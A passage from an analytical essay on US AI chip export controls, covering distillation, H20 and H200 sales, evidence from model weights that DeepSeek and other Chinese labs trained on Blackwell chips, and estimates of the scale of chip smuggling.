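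Most of these measurements put the lag at four to eight months, and they do not clearly show that it has grown since 2023. Liang estimated 12 to 18 months, but he may have been comparing DeepSeek with unreleased American models. So far, the evidence does not support the forecast that Chinese models would fall further behind. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could now reach nine months, which would still be within the range that Epoch AI has recorded.

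Chinese labs could be seriously short of chips even if their lag holds steady, because nobody knows how close they would be with unlimited chips. It also usually costs less to match an advance than to make it first.

### How much does distillation explain?

A lab can follow cheaply through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This saves the lab much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. If the answers come from an American company's online service, that company's chips also do the computing that produces them. Distillation can give a Chinese lab some of the benefit of chips it cannot buy.

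On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks. It is indeed common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

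Recent delays at Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, support the more modest claim. The Business Times reports that the company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter said that American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the new limits on overseas computing could push the release into 2027. Zhipu apparently needed both the outputs of American models and American chips. In the meantime it released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

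Brundage predicted in January 2025 that American companies would adapt if rivals distilled their models, and that having more chips would still be an advantage. If the safeguards hold, the lag over the next year should give a better idea of how much distillation has made up for the shortage. But the new rule on overseas computing arrived at almost the same time, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

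### Should the United States sell the H20 and H200?

The H20 became so contentious because inference is important. The chip is poor at training, but its memory transfers 4 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35. To produce each token, a chip reads the model's active parameters from memory and often does relatively little arithmetic with them, so the H20 is good for much of this work. Heim and Huang pointed out that it also suits long reasoning, producing training data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. They argued that since the United States had restricted high-bandwidth memory, it should deal with the H20 too.

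Supporters of chip sales to China cite Nvidia's revenue and its software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another company's chips takes work. Supporters say that Chinese developers who can buy the H20 will stay with CUDA, while those who cannot will help Huawei build an alternative. DeepSeek is already doing so. According to the leaked minutes, as Zhang reports them, it developed a programming language to reduce its reliance on CUDA, with a performance loss of only 1–2%. ChinaTalk adds that DeepSeek buys Huawei's chips mainly to support Chinese hardware, so sales of the H20 might not have kept it as an Nvidia customer.

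The case for banning sales of Nvidia's H20 to China depends largely on whether those chips add to China's computing power or replace Huawei chips. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so most of Nvidia's sales probably add computing power, which strengthens the case for a ban for now. That case would weaken if Huawei's production caught up, because Chinese companies could then buy Huawei's chips instead.

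Washington and Beijing have both changed their positions since April 2025.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | The US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences |
| 31 July 2025 | China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 |
| August 2025 | President Trump confirmed that the US government would take 15% of revenue from H20 sales to China; Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip |
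| 8 December 2025 | Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government |
| 13 January 2026 | BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for the H200 with case-by-case review |
| January 2026 | Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were blocking the H200, and later that Beijing had approved a first batch |
| 19 November 2026 | The US licensing rule for large-scale access to advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect |

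Allowing sales of the H200 was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has the H100's processing power and even faster memory than the H20, so it is good at both training and inference. Anyone who thought the H20 was too useful to sell has more reason to object to the H200. Beijing's reluctance has limited the concession's effect. In January 2026 Washington agreed to consider sales of this kind of chip to Chinese companies for use in China, but in November it restricted their use of such chips abroad.

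## Did DeepSeek use smuggled or restricted chips, and what would that prove?

Rules on chip sales matter less if Chinese labs can get banned chips anyway. After R1's release, some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had used banned chips and claimed to have used H800s to hide it. DeepSeek had a motive to lie, as CSIS points out, because Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China, and a Chinese company that said it had H100s would have been admitting to a breach of US law.

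### Which chips did DeepSeek have in early 2025?

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's chip supply comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consulting firm that cited anonymous industry sources. It estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had about 50,000 Hopper chips, plus 10,000 older A100s.

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Legal to buy in China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
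| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, at the time of the estimate |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

Many people heard this as 50,000 H100s. Amodei made the same slip in interviews and corrected it in a footnote to his essay, adding that the correction didn't change the situation much. It does change the accusation. DeepSeek could have obtained 50,000 H100s only by smuggling, whereas on SemiAnalysis's list only a fifth of the Hopper chips must have been smuggled goods. The correction also halves the computing power. Lin and Heim count 6.7 H20s to one H100 and treat the H800 as the H100's equal, which gives:

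10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 ÷ 6.7) ≈ 24,500 H100 equivalents

Even this may be too high, because the leaked minutes of Liang's meeting with investors imply a much smaller stock for early 2026. Chips owned by High-Flyer might explain some of the difference.

DeepSeek probably did train V3 on H800s, whatever other chips it owned. Ben Thompson, an industry analyst whom CSIS cites, noticed that many of V3's design choices are ideal for chips with a slow interconnect, such as the H800. Allen accepts this as a strong sign that DeepSeek used many H800s and that a lab can train a model like V3 on H800s alone. He adds that it does not show DeepSeek had only H800s, and some Chinese news reports claimed that the company trained R1 on H100s.

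DeepSeek also had little need to smuggle chips while it could buy H800s. The Information, a technology publication, reported that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling in the year when the A800 and H800 were legal. Nvidia described DeepSeek's advances as "fully export control compliant", but this is weaker evidence because Nvidia often cannot see what happens to its chips after the first sale.

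If DeepSeek had secretly trained V3 on H100s instead of H800s, the cost of the final run would hardly change, since the two chips have nearly the same processing power. But using H100s would undercut the defence of the controls by Allen, Lin and Heim, who attribute V3 to a flaw in the October 2022 rule that let Nvidia sell the H800. The same rule banned the H100, so DeepSeek would have got past the part of the rule that had no flaw. Defenders who accuse DeepSeek of lying about V3 therefore weaken their own best reply to the critics.

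### Traces of Blackwell in V4

The evidence about DeepSeek's later models is much stronger. On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The group examined only the published weights, or parameters, of models from DeepSeek and several other Chinese labs.

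Before training, a developer fills a model's weights with random numbers. A program generates these from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A GPU splits the job among parallel threads, and their number depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Chips with different core counts therefore arrange the numbers differently, even from the same seed. Training changes the weights but leaves a faint trace of their initial values. The group searched for the seed and layout that best reproduced this trace. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that the result therefore depends on a single inferred number, the thread count. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and its GB200 and GB300 have 152. All four belong to the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia may not sell to China without a licence, and nobody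 has reported a licence for any of them.

A search this large will find some good matches by luck. The group tried about 6 trillion combinations and measured each match in sigmas, a unit for how far a result stands above random variation. By a standard approximation, the best of N unrelated tries should reach about √(2 ln N):

√(2 × ln(6 × 10¹²)) ≈ 7.7 sigma

Unemployment Labs puts the figure at about 8. The strongest evidence for each of the six models that matched Blackwell ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, which rules out luck. A systematic error in the method is a more realistic worry, so the group checked 24 models whose developers had publicly disclosed their hardware, and its results matched the disclosures every time. The group also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips for DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

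| Lab | Last model to match only Hopper | First to match Blackwell | Estimated Blackwells for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1,000–1,500 and 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 1,100–1,650 |

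Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, has Hopper-era weights with a small part that matches Blackwell. The newest models the group could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper, so even large Chinese companies don't all train on Blackwells.

The chip estimates are rougher than the matches. The group estimated the arithmetic in each run as six operations per active parameter per token, then assumed the chips ran at 35% of their top speed for two or three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The same method gives 2,000–2,500 chips for V3, which includes the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. But the full range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000 chips.

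The trace shows only which chip created the initial weights. A lab could in theory create them on a few Blackwells and train the model on something else, though that would be odd for a model of this size. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same trace. The group excluded them for V4-Flash and thinks them very unlikely for the other five models. AMD's chips also need a licence. The method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200, so the Hopper match for V3 is consistent with DeepSeek's account but doesn't confirm it. The weights also don't show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

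### Did the Blackwells enter China?

In December 2025 The Information reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, the sources said the chips went legally to data centres in South-East Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then reportedly took the servers apart, got the parts through customs under false pretences and rebuilt the systems in China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched.

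In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips, but expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs of American hardware. The model's weights still contain one such sign.

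Both accounts came out before V4, and its weights later supported what they said about the type of chip. This makes the sources more credible about the location too, but their word is still the only evidence for it. The Information's account of the smuggling fits V4-Flash better than the larger V4-Pro. The smugglers it describes used servers with eight chips each. The B200 and B300, which match V4-Flash, come in such servers, but the GB200 and GB300, which match V4-Pro, usually come in racks of 72 chips that are much harder to move unnoticed. DeepSeek may have used another route for those, or started V4-Pro on chips outside China. At least one rack has reached China, however, as Bloomberg found a GB300 rack in a Chinese data centre and traced it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026).

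Using chips abroad is legally different from smuggling them. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu says in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Until the US rule of 19 November 2026, a company in Shenzhen could legally rent Blackwells in Malaysia, although selling them to its subsidiary there required a licence. Wccftech describes Chinese engineers who trained their models on rented servers in Malaysia, flying there with suitcases full of hard drives because this was faster than sending their training data over the internet.

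Some labs may both smuggle chips and rent them legally abroad. The US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). American politicians often treat smuggling and renting as one problem, but only smuggling shows that officials failed to enforce the rules. Labs can rent legally because of a gap in the rules, much as Nvidia could once sell the H800 to China.

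### How strong is the evidence of smuggling?

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with running a scheme to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Super Micro says it is cooperating with the investigation.

In December 2026, The New York Times reported unusually solid evidence that restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Its reporters read hundreds of pages of filings with China's central bank in which companies listed servers as collateral for loans. The filings gave serial numbers but did not name Nvidia, so the reporters looked up the numbers on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte. They found nearly 400 servers at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Most contained H100s or H200s, and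 28 contained Blackwells. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 3,000 chips, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. Many of the filings date from before the United States allowed sales of the H200.

The three companies have ties to Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. This Singapore company bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. US investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China, but Megaspeed denies this.

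Huang told the senators he now believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had long denied this, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls it his first public acknowledgement. He blamed the supply chain, where he said the chips go astray at "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had complied with the law and had found no proof against Megaspeed, although it stopped selling to the company in June 2025 after it got the impression that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia's staff to look in all the boxes. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is also investigating.

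Huang's admission carries weight because it hurts his own company. It also makes Nvidia's earlier denials less credible, including its reply to The Information about DeepSeek. But he did not say how many chips smugglers moved or which labs received them.

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled are less certain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), identified 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, the numbers implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips that don't exist. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024.

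Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China through the end of 2025. It measures the total in H100 equivalents, so a more powerful chip counts for more. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI thinks the true figure is probably higher, with a median estimate of 660,000 and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power.

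### Can smugglers hide $10 billion of trade?

These estimates can be used to test Amodei's argument that large-scale smuggling is hard to hide. He said a $10 billion trade would be hard to hide, though a $1 billion trade would not, and added that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle.

There are two ways to estimate the price of the chips. CNAS cites a report that one smuggled order of servers containing 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. Unemployment Labs assumes about $70,000 per Blackwell, based on the reported cost of a large installation in Malaysia. A Blackwell has roughly 2.3 times the processing power of an H100, so that is about $30,000 per H100 equivalent.

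| Epoch AI's estimate | H100 equivalents | Value at $30,000 each | Value at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | $8.7 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Median | 660,000 | $19.8 billion | $33 billion |
| High | 1.6 million | $48 billion | $80 billion |

Even the low estimate is about $10 billion. If there was little smuggling before October 2023, nearly all of this trade happened in just over two years.

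Amodei was right that a trade this size is hard to hide. Prosecutors and reporters have found signs of nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, worth $9–15 billion at these prices. The chips still seem to have reached China. His argument assumed the US government would stop a trade once it became visible, but in many cases the evidence came out only after the chips had arrived. His doubt about a million smuggled chips has held up better. The median estimate is well below a million H100 equivalents, and the number of physical chips is lower still because each Blackwell counts as more than two H100s.

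A single lab needs far less. At $70,000 each, the 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for V4-Pro would cost $140–175 million, and even 6,000 would cost $420 million. By Amodei's standard, smugglers can hide enough trade to supply a leading Chinese lab. They may be unable to supply one with the hundreds of thousands of chips that its American rivals use.

### What does smuggling imply for each side?

Critics can say that the controls reduce Nvidia's legal sales while Chinese labs train on its best chips anyway. This is a serious objection if smuggled chips provide a third of China's computing power. Better-written rules would not fix the problem, because the ban on selling Blackwells to China is already clear and the failure is in enforcing it.

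Defenders of the controls reply that nobody would go to this trouble for chips that didn't matter. CNAS attributes the demand to the better performance, larger supply and more mature software of Nvidia's chips. It counted 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, only two of which used Chinese chips. This is strong evidence against the idea that efficient methods have made advanced chips unnecessary. If DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's newest generation, scarcity contributed less to the model, which also weakens the claim that the controls backfired.

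But a high black-market price shows only that buyers want the chips, not that the controls work. That depends on how much computing power Chinese labs would have without the controls, and here the defenders have a reasonable case. Nvidia was delivering Blackwells in early 2025, and the first Chinese models with signs of Blackwell use appeared in April 2026. DeepSeek seems to have trained V4-Pro on about as many chips as V3, although each was faster, when American companies had clusters a hundred times as large.

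Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months, but Chinese labs stayed that close with help from smuggled and rented chips, so the lag might be longer if governments enforced the rules. This supports the argument for export controls, but it also makes that argument hard to disprove, because defenders of the controls can blame leaks whenever a Chinese model does well.

Better enforcement would properly test the export controls. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require overseas buyers to run software that tracks the location of its chips, and Congress is considering two bills that would add controls. If smuggling falls sharply and Chinese models still keep pace, defenders of the controls will need an explanation other than smuggling.
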